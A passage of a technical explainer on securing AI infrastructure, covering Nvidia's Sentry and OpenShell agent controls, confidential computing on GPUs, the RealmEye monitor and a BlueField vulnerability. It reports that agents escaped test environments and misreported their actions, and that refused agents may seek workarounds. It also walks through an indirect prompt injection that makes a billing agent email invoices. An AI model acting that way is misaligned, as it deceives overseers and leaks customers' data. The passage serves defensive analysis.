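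On a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the method reduced the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5%, with a false-positive rate of 0.01%. That would slow the thief by a factor of more than 200. If the method worked equally well for the chatbot in this example, the theft would take at least 19 months instead of 2.9 days. The verifier needs its own copy of the model and enough computing power to rerun some of the answers, so it belongs on a separate trusted server. A DPU could send that server a copy of the outgoing answers that an intruder on the host could not falsify.

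## Nvidia Sentry and agents that call tools

Nvidia announced Sentry in September 2026 to deal with AI agents that misuse their own permissions. Sentry runs on BlueField-4 DPUs, where it monitors agents and controls their access to models, tools and data. Vault can stop a program from reading files it has no permission to read, and Argus can report a program that shouldn't be running. Neither helps much against an agent that misuses its permissions, because the agent may be the right program, in the right container, with an unaltered hash, and still do something its owner never wanted.

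### What an agent adds

Agents work in a loop. A program called a harness sends a language model the task and a list of tools, such as a database search or an email service. The model replies with a request to use one of them. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model, which chooses the next step. This loop can repeat hundreds of times in a long task.

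A web server does roughly what its programmers wrote, but an agent can also, as Nvidia notes, write and run new code or create other agents for parts of the job. It usually holds credentials for the systems it works with. In a single session, it may read both private files and text from strangers, such as web pages and incoming email. Plenty of ordinary software does one of these things, but the combination is dangerous because a stranger's text can influence a program that has both private data and a way to send it out.

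Nvidia's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the company's AI Red Team, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems, assessed several agents over six months and kept finding the same four faults. Agents lacked access controls, had tools that could run arbitrary code, had no limits on outgoing connections, or left passwords and keys in plain text. All four have well-known remedies, but an agent that has the right permissions and uses them badly is harder to protect against.

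Such an agent can do harm over an ordinary network connection. Suppose a coding agent submits malicious code to a public software project, then opens fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. A firewall that checks only addresses and ports would let the agent do both, as long as the operator permitted connections to the sites involved.

Nvidia (2026) says it launched Sentry because several AI labs had reported that agents broke out of their test environments, and some of these agents misreported what they had done. Nvidia calls an agent's departure from its operator's instructions "agent drift". *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform With 100 Industry Partners* (Abinaya, 2026) lists the causes Nvidia gives: ambiguous prompts, policy restrictions, bugs, missing tools and long-running tasks, none of which requires an attacker.

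### The only path to the model

Sentry is half of the Open Agent Safety Platform, which Nvidia announced on September 28, 2026. The other half, OpenShell, is software that runs on the same server as the agents and restricts them. *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes Sentry as optional. In October Nvidia added the OpenShell Reference Architecture, which *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents* (Gibson, 2026) describes as an extension of OpenShell to a full set of infrastructure. The architecture runs harnesses and tools on servers with Nvidia's Vera CPUs, models on Vera Rubin GPU systems, and Sentry on BlueField-4.

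Because this division puts the model on a different machine from the agent, every call to the model has to cross the network. According to Nvidia, BlueField-4 sits on the agent server's only path to the model. For model calls, this layout meets one of Anderson's conditions for a checkpoint, that it must always be invoked, as long as the operator gives the server no other route.

An agent can't choose its next step without a model, so a DPU that closes the path to the model also stops the agent. Programs that the agent has already started could keep running, and the operator would need other controls to stop them.

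Much of the agent's work is also visible at the DPU. The harness puts tool results into the conversation, so text from a local file usually crosses the DPU in the next call to the model. The model's reply, including any tool call, crosses it too before the harness can act on it. Sentry inspects traffic in both directions, so in principle it could block a harmful tool call even if the tool itself never uses the network.

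### How Sentry checks a request

DOCA Tower, Sentry's gateway, handles the agent's traffic. Nvidia built it on Envoy, an open-source proxy that receives network requests and passes them on. Avlasov and Hughberg (2026), in *Envoy*, point out that in a system of agents, the network carries model calls, tool calls and messages between agents. A proxy can therefore apply one set of rules to all three.

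These requests are normally encrypted with TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. Akamai's *TLS and mTLS support* explains how a proxy can read such traffic. The proxy presents a certificate, decrypts the request, applies its rules and opens a new encrypted connection to the destination. For Tower to do this, the agent's software has to accept Tower's certificate, which somebody must first install on the host or in the agent's container. Without the certificate, the connection should fail, which is safer than letting unread traffic through.

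Nvidia's post about Sentry includes an AI-generated summary that gives more detail on the checks, though Nvidia warns that the summary may be incomplete. According to the summary, Tower compares each request with rules for Open Policy Agent, an open-source program that applies written policies. SPIFFE's *OPA Authorization with Envoy and X.509-SVIDs*, a tutorial that combines the same two programs, treats a requester's identity and permissions as separate matters. In Sentry, Argus helps establish identity by reading host memory. A rule can require that a request come from a container with the expected hash, or from one that contains only approved software.

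Sentry also uses classifiers, AI models that sort messages into categories such as normal and suspicious. These can run inline, where the request waits for the result, or out of band, where the request goes ahead while a classifier examines it. Only an inline classifier can prevent the action. Arcjet's *AI agent security* similarly says that software that reads the record of a refund after an agent has issued it is only observing.

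If Sentry detects a violation, the DPU can quarantine the agent, according to Nvidia within milliseconds. How useful that is depends on what the agent is sending. Suppose quarantine takes 5 milliseconds:

- A 50-kilobyte email takes 0.04 milliseconds to send at 10 gigabits per second, so it is gone long before the quarantine begins.
- At BlueField-4's full speed of 800 gigabits per second, 500 megabytes could leave in 5 milliseconds. That is 0.05% of a 1-terabyte model.

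Fast quarantine therefore protects well against the theft of a large model but poorly against a single harmful message. The 5 milliseconds also start only once Sentry detects the problem, and detection may take much longer.

### How OpenShell differs

OpenShell runs on the same server as the agent but outside the agent's sandbox, a restricted environment for running untrusted software. Nvidia (2026) lists four components. The sandbox limits the files and processes an agent can use. A supervisor, which runs separately from the sandbox, checks outgoing requests and controls access to credentials. A gateway creates and removes sandboxes and manages their policies. (It is a different program from Tower, which Nvidia also calls a gateway.)

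The fourth component, the policy prover, checks the rules themselves. An organization sets a ceiling on what any of its agents may do, and the prover uses formal verification to check that a particular agent's policy stays below it. If *P* is the set of actions the policy permits and *C* is the set the ceiling permits, the prover has to establish that:

*P* ⊆ *C*

This can catch a mistake such as a team giving its agent access to the payroll system when the ceiling forbids it. But it does not show whether an agent will have a good reason for an action that both sets permit.

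| | OpenShell | Sentry |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | On the host, outside the agent's sandbox | On the BlueField-4 card |
| What it can block | File access, processes and outgoing requests | Traffic that crosses the card |
| How it monitors the agent | Directly, through the host's operating system | Through network traffic and Argus's memory readings |
| If an agent takes over the host's kernel | Its restrictions may fail | Network checks continue, but Argus's readings may be false |
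| Hardware | Many kinds of server | BlueField-4 |

The case for a second layer is that sandboxes sometimes fail. Network World's *Nvidia built the AI factory* notes that in 2025 Wiz Research disclosed a critical flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit that could let a program escape from its container. An agent that escaped from OpenShell's sandbox in a similar way might be able to disable the supervisor, but it would still have to get its traffic past the DPU.

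Sentry can't replace OpenShell, though. If an agent deletes files from a local disk, the deletion itself never crosses the card. OpenShell can stop it with an ordinary file permission, but Sentry could stop it only if the model's reply spelled out the deletion and Sentry recognized it.

### One task, from complaint to email

Suppose a company uses an agent to answer billing complaints. A customer writes that the company charged them twice in October. The agent can use a folder of complaints, a billing database and an email service, and the company has written rules for each.

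The agent first opens the complaint, a file on shared storage. If the company uses Vault, a rule can let agents in this container read the complaints folder but not change it. The complaint's text then crosses the DPU again in the next model call, where Tower could scan it for data the company doesn't want to send to a model, such as card numbers. No rule can determine whether the complaint is true, or whether a sentence in it is meant to inform the company or instruct the agent.

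Next, the model requests the customer's October invoices. The harness sends the query to the database through a web interface, so Tower can decrypt it and see which table, customer number and columns it specifies. A rule allows the agent to read invoices for one customer at a time, up to 50 rows, and Tower would refuse a request for the whole table.

A better rule would require the customer number to match the complaint. But Tower would then need to identify the agent's current complaint from a source that the agent could not alter. Even then, Tower could not determine whether the agent needed the customer's home address as well as the amounts.

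The agent might now run a short script to add up the invoices. The script runs entirely on the host, so nothing crosses the card. OpenShell can limit what the script does. Argus might report the script if it runs long enough to appear in a scan.

Finally, the agent emails the customer to apologize and promise a refund. Tower can read the recipient, subject and message. A rule allows email only to the address on the customer's account, with no attachments, and Tower can check both conditions exactly. It can't check that the refund is the right amount. A classifier might detect another customer's details in the message, but might also miss them.

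The rules still prevent serious harm. A malfunctioning agent could not download the whole database, change an invoice or write to a stranger. But the quality of the agent's decisions depends on the model.

### A permitted call made for a bad reason

A language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by putting instructions in something the model will read. In the indirect form of the attack, the attacker never communicates with the agent directly. Nvidia lists emails and PDFs as typical places to hide the instructions.

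Suppose the company expands the agent's job to include late deliveries, so the agent can now look up couriers' web pages and email couriers as well as customers. Someone plants a sentence on one of those pages telling support agents to send the customer's billing history to an address at the courier. The agent reads the invoices of the customer whose complaint it is handling and emails them to that address, which is approved, so neither action breaks the rules.

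An employee might have asked for the same email for a legitimate reason, such as a dispute over a delivery charge. Tower would then receive an identical request from an identical process. A rule that depends only on the request and the process must give the same answer in both cases. The company could forbid all such emails, but that would also block the useful ones.

Argus's readings don't help here because the agent is exactly the program the company installed. The policy prover doesn't help either if the company's ceiling permits email to couriers.

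Sentry has one advantage over a check that examines each request in isolation, because the whole conversation with the model crosses the DPU, including the planted sentence. A classifier could compare the company's original instructions with the agent's actions and flag that the instruction to send billing records came from a web page. This is probably the best use of Sentry's position, but it relies on a model's judgement, which can be wrong.

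Another option is to reduce an agent's permissions after it reads outside text. For example, once the agent has opened a web page, the company could require an employee to approve any email containing billing data. That rule needs a record of what the agent has read but not an explanation of why it acted. Mascellino reports that Salesforce has connected OpenShell to Slack, where users can approve or reject an agent's requests for more permissions. That system could support this kind of approval. Human approval would work best for rare and important actions, because people who must approve hundreds of requests a day soon stop reading them carefully.

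Narrow agents are easier to control in this way than general ones. A billing agent uses the same few tools in much the same order every day, so its rules can be strict. A coding agent may have good reason to submit code to many public projects, and a rule about which sites it can reach would not stop it from submitting malicious code to one of them. To catch that, a person or classifier would have to understand the code.

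### What the checks cost

Tower can't inspect an encrypted request without decrypting it on the DPU. The DPU therefore holds users' prompts, the model's answers and whatever the agent has read from files and databases. Requests to outside services often include the passwords or keys that authorize them, and Tower can read those too. An intruder who took over the DPU could collect all of this from every agent on the server.

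An operator who runs Argus can already read the host's memory from the DPU, but finding a conversation in raw memory takes effort. Tower makes access easier because it decrypts conversations in normal operation. This is hard to reconcile with designs that hide prompts from the operator. Sentry also keeps tamper-evident records for investigators. If those records include prompts, the operator has another store of private data to protect.

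Decryption needs keys and certificates, which the operator has to protect and renew. According to its documentation, Cilium, networking software that also uses Envoy, originally stored a separate copy of these secrets for each rule that decrypted traffic, so a large installation could end up with many copies of the same secret. Cilium has since added a better method. Nvidia's description of Tower doesn't explain how it stores its keys.

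Speed is probably not the main difficulty, at least for decryption. Nvidia says one rack of Vera CPUs can support over 11,000 agent environments at once. Suppose each agent calls its model 100 times an hour and sends 100,000 tokens, or about 400 kilobytes, each time:

11,000 × 100 × 400 KB = 440 GB per hour, or about 1 Gb/s

That is for the entire rack, and it is a tiny fraction of what a single BlueField-4 can carry. Tetrate's *Doubling Envoy throughput on NVIDIA BlueField 3* reports that Envoy ran about twice as fast on the older card after Tetrate, which sells Envoy-based software, moved encryption off the Arm cores and left the policy checks on them. Tetrate did not test Tower, but its result suggests that decrypting agents' text on a DPU is practical.

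Classifiers need far more computing power. A classifier would have to process about 31 million tokens per second to read every one of those conversations in full, or about 300,000 per second to read only the newest 1,000 tokens of each call. Operators may therefore need separate hardware, which Nvidia wants to sell them. On December 1, 2026, Nvidia announced that security companies had run their agent safety models up to 20 times faster on its Groq 3 LPX system than on existing systems.

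Faster classifiers still make mistakes. If 11,000 agents each make 100 calls an hour, there are 1.1 million calls to check every hour. If one call in a million is malicious, and a classifier catches 90% of malicious calls but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, it would produce about 1 correct alarm and 1,100 false ones each hour. If every alarm triggered an automatic quarantine, the operator could lose up to a tenth of its agents every hour to false alarms. If people reviewed the alarms first, they would be too slow to stop most attacks.

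Attackers also try to deceive classifiers. Nvidia's red team found that attackers routinely get around language models used as judges and safety instructions in prompts. Arcjet, which sells its own security products, warns that a second model adds delay and cost, and gives attackers another target for prompt injection. It recommends running simple, exact checks first and using a model only afterwards. Sentry combines written rules with classifiers, so operators can follow that advice.

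Written rules are cheaper to run, but operators must update them for each new tool or supplier. An outdated rule may block useful work or leave an old permission open. Overly strict rules can also be dangerous. Nvidia lists policy restrictions and missing tools among the causes of agent drift, so an agent that is refused might look for another way to finish its task. Operators should give agents a clear way to report that they are stuck, and should investigate repeated refusals.

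Sentry is easiest to use when one company owns both the agents and the servers. On a rented server, the cloud operator may find it hard to write the rules because it doesn't know what its tenants' agents are for, and the tenants can't configure the DPU unless the operator lets them. The operator could let tenants submit their own rules, but it would have to make sure that one tenant's rules could not affect another's traffic.

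### What is available and what Nvidia has shown

OpenShell is available now as open-source software, so outsiders can read and test its code. It doesn't need a Vera CPU or a BlueField card. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia's scale-in play* (2026) gives OpenShell's version number as 0.1.0, which usually indicates an early release. In its December announcement, Nvidia named IBM, Palantir, Perplexity and ServiceNow among the US companies that had adopted it.

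Sentry's availability is much less clear. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *英伟达发布OpenShell参考架构，称可毫秒级阻止AI智能体越权* (2026), described the reference architecture as available on October 21. But a reference architecture is a design for others to build from, so this doesn't show that customers can install Sentry. Nvidia's BlueField product page promotes Sentry without giving a release date.

The same page repeats the claim that Sentry can quarantine threats in milliseconds even on a compromised host, but gives no test results. The claim is plausible for the last stage, when the card blocks an agent's traffic, because network hardware can apply a new rule quickly. It is much less informative about the whole process, which includes detecting the threat. Nvidia does report speed measurements by the cloud company CoreWeave, in which sandboxes started more than three times as fast on Vera as on a leading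 x86 processor, but these don't measure security.

No independent security test of Sentry appears to be public as of early December 2026. More than 100 organizations, including Anthropic and Microsoft, are working with the Open Agent Safety Platform, but Nvidia's list of partners does not show how well the platform works. SiliconANGLE, whose analysis draws on an interview with an Nvidia executive, notes that the product gives Nvidia a larger role in its customers' infrastructure.

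A useful test would give agents ordinary tasks, plant malicious instructions in some of the material they read, and run the tasks with OpenShell alone and then with Sentry added. It should count the harmful actions Sentry prevented and the legitimate tasks it interrupted. Until someone publishes such a comparison, companies can reasonably start with OpenShell and strict limits on each agent's permissions, which they will need whether or not they later buy the DPUs.

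## Confidential computing, which keeps the operator out

Argus, Vault and Sentry all give the operator a better view of what a tenant's server is doing, but some tenants don't want the operator to see their workloads. Confidential computing uses features of the processor and GPU to keep the operator's software from accessing a workload while it runs. A DPU protects the operator and other tenants from the host, but the operator controls the DPU, so a confidential workload normally treats it as untrusted too.

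AI developers have the strongest reason to want confidential computing when their model runs in someone else's building. According to Nvidia, SpaceXAI and Dell use it to protect model weights on customers' premises, where the customer is the operator and could otherwise copy the weights. Nitro customers have to trust Amazon to keep its promise, whereas confidential computing moves much of that trust to the companies that make the processor and GPU.

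### From an encrypted file to a running model

Suppose a developer wants to run a secret model on a server that another company operates. The developer encrypts the weights, uploads them, and leaves the key with a key broker, a separate service that releases keys only to machines that pass its checks. The server has an Nvidia GPU, and its processor supports Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, so it can run a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the hypervisor can't read.

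Nvidia has published few details of how its GPUs join such a machine. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the process on an H100, an older Nvidia GPU, by intercepting messages between the chip and its software. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how the key broker works. Together they give roughly this sequence:

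1. The operator's hypervisor starts the confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has, and records a hash of the software that it loaded.
2. The GPU starts in confidential mode. Its security processors check Nvidia's signature on each piece of firmware before running it. Normally an administrator on the host can read GPU memory directly, but in this mode a firewall blocks the host from the protected part.
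3. Nvidia's driver, inside the virtual machine, agrees on a shared secret with the GPU. They derive session keys from it, 44 of them on an H100, for different kinds of traffic.
4. The virtual machine checks that the GPU is genuine. The GPU signs a report of its firmware with a key that traces back to a secret fused into the chip at the factory. A verifier compares the measurements in the report with Nvidia's reference values, and asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of the certificates.
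5. The virtual machine asks the key broker for the key to the weights, and sends it the evidence about the processor and GPU. An attestation service compares this evidence with the values the developer expects. It can ask Intel or Nvidia to check the evidence from their own hardware.
6. If the evidence passes, the virtual machine receives a token and exchanges it for the key. It then decrypts the weights in its protected memory.
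7. To move the weights to the GPU, the virtual machine encrypts them again with a session key and puts them in a staging buffer, an area of memory that the host can also read. The GPU copies the encrypted data, checks that nobody has changed it, and decrypts it into its own protected memory.

The fifth and sixth steps make attestation useful, because a signed report has no effect unless someone withholds the key from machines that fail the check. The developer, or someone the developer trusts, has to run the key broker, because an operator who ran it could send the key to any machine.

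Prompts go through the staging buffer in the same way, and answers return by the reverse route. Nvidia warns that its protection does not cover network connections or storage outside the virtual machine, so the tenant's applications must set up their own secure channels. If the users' encrypted connections end inside the virtual machine, the DPU carries data it can't read.

### What the host can still learn or change

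Gu and colleagues tested the GPU's firewall by trying to read about 4.2 million control register locations on the H100 from the host. With confidential mode on, 99.78% returned zero. Another 1,042 returned other values, and public documentation doesn't explain what all of them do.

The staging buffers leaked more information. The driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU, but not most of the information about where each command is in the queue. A malicious host could follow the driver's activity and might be able to repeat, drop or reorder commands. Gu and colleagues also found that the time a transfer took could reveal its size. They reported these problems to Nvidia. The leaks they describe reveal what the machine is doing, not the weights or prompts. However, Gu and colleagues could not fully assess the main path for GPU programs because Nvidia's software for it is closed-source.

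A confidential virtual machine doesn't protect a tenant from bugs in the tenant's own programs, and the operator can still switch the machine off or refuse to run it.

Large models add another difficulty because they need several GPUs. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 leaves traffic between GPUs over NVLink unprotected, but the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts it. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) ran two confidential tenants at once on a server with eight Blackwell B300 GPUs, and each tenant could see only its own two GPUs. But the tenants could not verify the program that set up the NVLink partitions or the routing tables it wrote. The operator runs that program, so a tenant with several GPUs still has to trust the operator to some extent.

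Sources disagree about whether GPUs encrypt their memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* says that Blackwell does, whereas Yin and Wang say that a firewall protects the memory without encryption. Yin and Wang rely partly on work by Gu and colleagues, who studied the H100, so the question is open for Blackwell. The answer matters mainly if an attacker can probe the chip, because the firewall should stop the operator's software either way.

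### TDISP and what it would mean to admit a DPU

Staging buffers are slow because the processor has to encrypt and copy everything that passes through them. A standard called TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) would remove them by letting a virtual machine admit a device to its protected area.

Under TDISP, trusted firmware on the server tells the device to lock the settings of one of its interfaces, so that the host can't change them unnoticed. The virtual machine then checks a signed report from the device and decides whether to accept the device. If it does, the device can read and write the machine's private memory directly. The device loses this access if the locked settings change. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that a companion standard, IDE, encrypts the PCIe link to protect it from physical tampering. The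 processor and GPU must support TDISP, and any PCIe switch between them must let the encrypted traffic through. Yin and Wang wrote in 2026 that TDISP had not yet reached mainstream software.

A DPU is also a PCIe device, so a virtual machine could in principle admit one. Packets and files could then go straight into protected memory. But the tenant would have to trust a card whose operating system the operator chooses. Attestation could show which software the card was running, and the tenant could refuse versions it didn't recognize. The tenant would then have to review every update, including urgent security fixes, or accept the operator's word for them.

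TDISP admits a device interface into the tenant's trust boundary, which need not include everything on the card. A DPU could perhaps offer its network hardware to the tenant and keep its Arm cores outside that boundary. This would help only if the card reliably prevented software on those cores from using the interface's access to private memory.

Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues (2025) show in *TNIC* how small the trusted part of a network card can be. They assume that an attacker controls the host and may try to reprogram the card. The trusted part is a block of logic that holds keys and message counters, which is far less to trust than a commercial DPU that runs Ubuntu. The block adds an authentication code to every outgoing message and checks the code on every incoming one, so the host can't forge or replay messages. They formally verified its protocols, and TNIC's latency was a third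 to a fifth that of software protected by the processor. TNIC authenticates messages but isn't designed to hide them, and it doesn't use TDISP.

### Which Nvidia systems support it

Nvidia supports confidential computing on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs. Nvidia says that on the Vera Rubin NVL72, one protected area can cover all 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in the rack and the links between them.

Customers can use confidential virtual machines or confidential containers, which put each group of containers in its own small virtual machine. On October 21, 2026, Nvidia added a third option, Confidential Bare Metal. It lets AI developers run models on dedicated servers in other companies' datacenters and manage the software themselves, according to the Chinese news report *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (界面新闻, 2026). At the same time, Nvidia extended support to the Grace Blackwell NVL72 and to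 eight-GPU Rubin systems with x86 processors.

Nvidia says the new option keeps the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary. Developers should ask how it keeps the operator's DPU out of the host's memory.

### How much speed it costs

Nvidia says in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* that a protected system achieves 98% of the performance of an unprotected one. Two teams outside Nvidia have measured the performance of Blackwell GPUs with Intel TDX. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested a server with eight B200s, and Yin and Wang tested the newer B300.

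| Workload | Loss of speed | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Large model on four GPUs, well configured | About 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Same model on eight GPUs | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One GPU, standard software that sends each command separately | 35–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One GPU with a light, steady load | 1.1% | Yin and Wang |
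| One GPU at full load, default settings | 13–28% | Yin and Wang |

Confidential computing hardly slows the GPU itself. On the B300, a standard matrix multiplication ran at 99.8% of its normal speed. Nearly all the slowdown comes from moving data and commands between protected areas. A single stream of work could send the B300 only 11 gigabytes per second, compared with 55 without protection, and each small transfer also carries a fixed overhead.

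Software can avoid much of this slowdown by crossing the boundary less often. Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program that sent the GPU about 181 commands for each step of text generation. Each step took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode, but only 1.04 times as long when they bundled the commands into one. Yin and Wang tested vLLM, a common inference program, and recovered 57% of the lost performance on one model by turning off a setting that tries to overlap transfers. The setting normally makes vLLM faster, but under confidential computing the transfers have to run one at a time anyway.

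Loading data was worse at first. The default software took 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model, but a loader designed for confidential mode cut this to 8.4 seconds. When a conversation's KV cache was restored from host memory, the wait for the first word rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds, until the same vLLM setting reduced it to 413.

Nvidia's 98% is therefore realistic for a well-configured inference service, but customers shouldn't expect it from standard software. The two teams work for Confidential.ai and Phala, which both have a commercial interest in confidential computing. Most of the B300 figures come from single runs, and neither team measured traffic between servers, which the largest models depend on.

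### Argus can't see inside

Argus needs to read the host's memory, but a confidential virtual machine blocks untrusted devices from reading its private memory. The DPU can still inspect the operator's own hypervisor and the buffers that the virtual machine shares with the host, but it can't read the list of programs running inside the virtual machine. Vault therefore can't use Argus to check which program is requesting files, even if the requests go through the DPU. Sentry can decrypt the virtual machine's traffic only if the tenant accepts its certificate.

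Confidential computing also protects an intruder inside the virtual machine. A rootkit can evade the tenant's security software, and the encryption hides it from the operator. No DPU setting can fix this, because any access that let Argus search for malware would also let the operator search for prompts.

The tenant could still run its own monitor if neither the operator nor the intruder could reach it. On AMD processors, the research system 00SEVen runs one inside the virtual machine, at a higher privilege level than the operating system. Arm's version of confidential computing, CCA, has no such levels within a virtual machine.

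### RealmEye, a monitor for the tenant

*RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) solves this for Arm by putting the monitor in the Realm Management Monitor (RMM), a trusted program that manages protected virtual machines from beneath their operating systems. The hardware already lets the RMM read these virtual machines' memory and prevents the hypervisor from accessing it.

Whenever the hypervisor calls the RMM to resume a protected machine, the RMM can scan the machine first. It reads the machine's saved processor registers, uses them to find the kernel's data, and goes through the list of processes. It can also examine the system-call table, which holds the addresses of the kernel code that handles programs' requests. Rootkits often change this table so that requests go to their own code. The RMM encrypts the result so that the hypervisor can't read it when passing it to the tenant.

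A malicious operator might alert a rootkit before a scan, giving it time to hide its changes. RealmEye therefore has a mode in which the RMM schedules scans without notifying the hypervisor.

Qu and colleagues tested RealmEye with Diamorphine, a real Linux rootkit. RealmEye found a process that the machine's own tools no longer listed and both system-call entries that Diamorphine had changed, with no false alarms. But Diamorphine is a fairly easy target because it leaves the kernel's process list intact. A rootkit that removed its process from that list would escape the check for hidden processes.

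Two parts of the design also look weaker than Qu and colleagues suggest. RealmEye finds the system-call table by starting from a register called VBAR_EL1, which they say an intruder cannot forge from inside the machine. But an Arm kernel can normally write to that register, so an intruder who controls the kernel could try to direct the scan to a decoy. The encrypted result contains only a process count and a status code, with no date or serial number, so a malicious hypervisor could apparently send the tenant an old result from before the break-in.

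With RealmEye, the tenant has to trust the processor, its lowest-level firmware and the RMM, all of which a protected machine on Arm already relies on. However, RealmEye adds code to the RMM that has to interpret data an intruder may have prepared. Argus creates the same kind of risk on a DPU, but a bug in the RMM could expose every protected machine on the server.

Qu and colleagues had no commercial CCA hardware to test on, so they measured the cost on Arm's simulator:

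- Listing 50 processes took about 1.16 million cycles.
- Finding and checking the system-call table took about 192 million cycles.
- Every individual command from the tenant had a fixed cost of about 502 microseconds, mostly for communication between the hypervisor and the RMM.

At 3 billion cycles per second, the two scans would take about 0.4 and 64 milliseconds. These are rough estimates, because the simulator doesn't model the processor's caches. A 64-millisecond pause every few minutes would barely affect a chatbot, but a pause that long every second would take up 6% of the time.

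RealmEye reports to the tenant, so the operator still lacks the visibility that Argus loses on confidential machines. An operator who wants evidence that such a machine is free of malware would have to ask the tenant for the results. Like Argus, RealmEye does not read GPU memory.

### Attacks by someone who can open the server

Operators control the building as well as the software. Gu and colleagues write that Nvidia's design assumes an attacker who may have physical access to the server and may tamper with the link between processor and GPU. The design does not cover sophisticated attacks such as opening the chip's package to probe the memory inside.

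Main memory is easier to reach because it sits on separate modules. Since 2025, several academic teams have placed inexpensive circuit boards between the processor and these modules to defeat memory encryption on Intel and AMD servers. Some of the teams extracted keys that a processor uses for attestation. With such a key, a dishonest operator could make an unprotected machine look protected, and the key broker would then send that machine the key that decrypts the weights.

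Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind. That is a serious limitation for a technology that customers buy because they don't trust the operator. The attacks require someone to tamper with a particular server, so guards, cameras and locked racks still help. Developers with valuable models should find out who controls these protections and release keys only to servers in buildings they have checked.

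### Using both

A DPU and confidential computing protect different parties, so an operator can use them together. Lambda, a cloud company, rents out bare-metal GPU servers behind BlueField cards in zero-trust mode. That mode keeps tenants out of the DPU but doesn't by itself hide their memory from it. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* describes a rack with both Astra and confidential computing.

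In such a rack, the DPU can still separate tenants' networks and limit how much data leaves a server, because neither task requires it to read memory or decrypt traffic. The limit on outgoing data also helps the tenant, because encryption won't stop an intruder inside the virtual machine from sending out the weights.

The table below shows who can read a tenant's data, besides the tenant's own software and anyone who has broken into that software. It assumes that the tenant rents a virtual machine, that users' encrypted connections end inside that machine, that the protections work as designed, and that there is no physical attack.

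| Arrangement | Prompts | Weights | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary host | The operator, and anyone who takes over the hypervisor | The same people, from host or GPU memory | The same people, who can take the encryption keys from the virtual machine's memory |
| DPU alone | The operator, unless it has removed its own access, and anyone who takes over the hypervisor or a DPU that can read host memory | The same people, although a DPU tool such as Argus reads only the copies in host memory | The same people, by taking the keys from memory or decrypting the traffic at a gateway on the DPU |
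| Confidential computing alone | Nobody else | Nobody else | The operator sees addresses, sizes and timing, but not contents |
| Both | Nobody else, unless the tenant lets a gateway on the DPU decrypt its traffic | Nobody else | The operator sees addresses, sizes and timing, and the contents only if the tenant accepts the gateway's certificate |

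## A flaw in the DPU itself, CVE-2026-65094

A DPU can protect an operator only if tenants can't run their own code on it. In July 2026, Nvidia disclosed a flaw in BlueField-3 that could let them do so. The flaw, catalogued as CVE-2026-65094, is in Virtio-Net, the software that presents virtual network cards to the machines a DPU serves.

Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* (2026), which summarizes Nvidia's bulletin, describes the attacker as a virtual machine user with few privileges who sends a malicious message. Nvidia found the flaw itself, and there were no reports of exploitation when it disclosed the flaw.

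### A virtual network card and its input

Virtio is a common standard for virtual devices such as network cards, and Linux includes drivers for it. Traditionally, a program on the host called QEMU imitates the card. According to Nvidia's *DOCA Virtio-net Service Guide*, BlueField can take over all of this work, handling both the packets and the commands that configure the card. The guest (the system inside the virtual machine) needs no Nvidia driver, and one DPU can present up to about 1,000 such devices.

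To send a packet, the guest's driver leaves it in memory with a short record of its address and length. The DPU reads the record, fetches the packet and passes it to the operator's virtual switch. The driver can also request changes to the card's settings, and software on the DPU has to interpret and respond to each request.

A tenant controls the guest, so they can replace the driver and put any values in these records and requests. The DPU has to accept some input from the guest to give it a network, so it must check every value before using it. One missing check may be enough for an attack. BlueField's zero-trust mode doesn't solve this, because it leaves the ordinary network interface open.

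### What the 9.0 score includes

CVE-2026-65094 is a "write-what-where" error, which lets an attacker choose both a value and the location in memory where a program stores it. Memory holds permissions and the addresses of code the program will run next, as well as ordinary data, so an attacker who changes the right location may be able to take control of the program.

Nvidia gave the flaw a severity score of 9.0 out of 10 under version 3.1 of CVSS, a standard formula. Cyber Security News reports four of the ratings behind the score:

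- The attack vector is "adjacent", so the attacker must be close to the target, for example on the same network, and can't attack from just anywhere on the internet.
- The attacker needs only low privileges.
- Nobody else has to click on or approve anything.
- The scope changes, which means that the damage can spread beyond the component that contains the flaw.

With these four ratings, the formula gives 9.0 only if the attack is not complex and could seriously damage confidentiality, integrity and availability. The score would be 8.0 if the scope did not change, that is, if the attack did not cross a security boundary.

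In a public cloud, "adjacent" includes anyone who rents a virtual machine on a vulnerable server, and any outsider who breaks into such a machine. Nvidia cautions that its ratings are averages across many installations. The risk is much lower for a company that runs only its own software than for one that rents machines to strangers.

Nvidia fixed the flaw in Virtio-Net 25.10.6, the general release, and in the long-term support releases 25.10.2, 24.10.50 and 23.10.23. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) lists the same fixed versions and dates them to July 28.

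### Where the attacker starts

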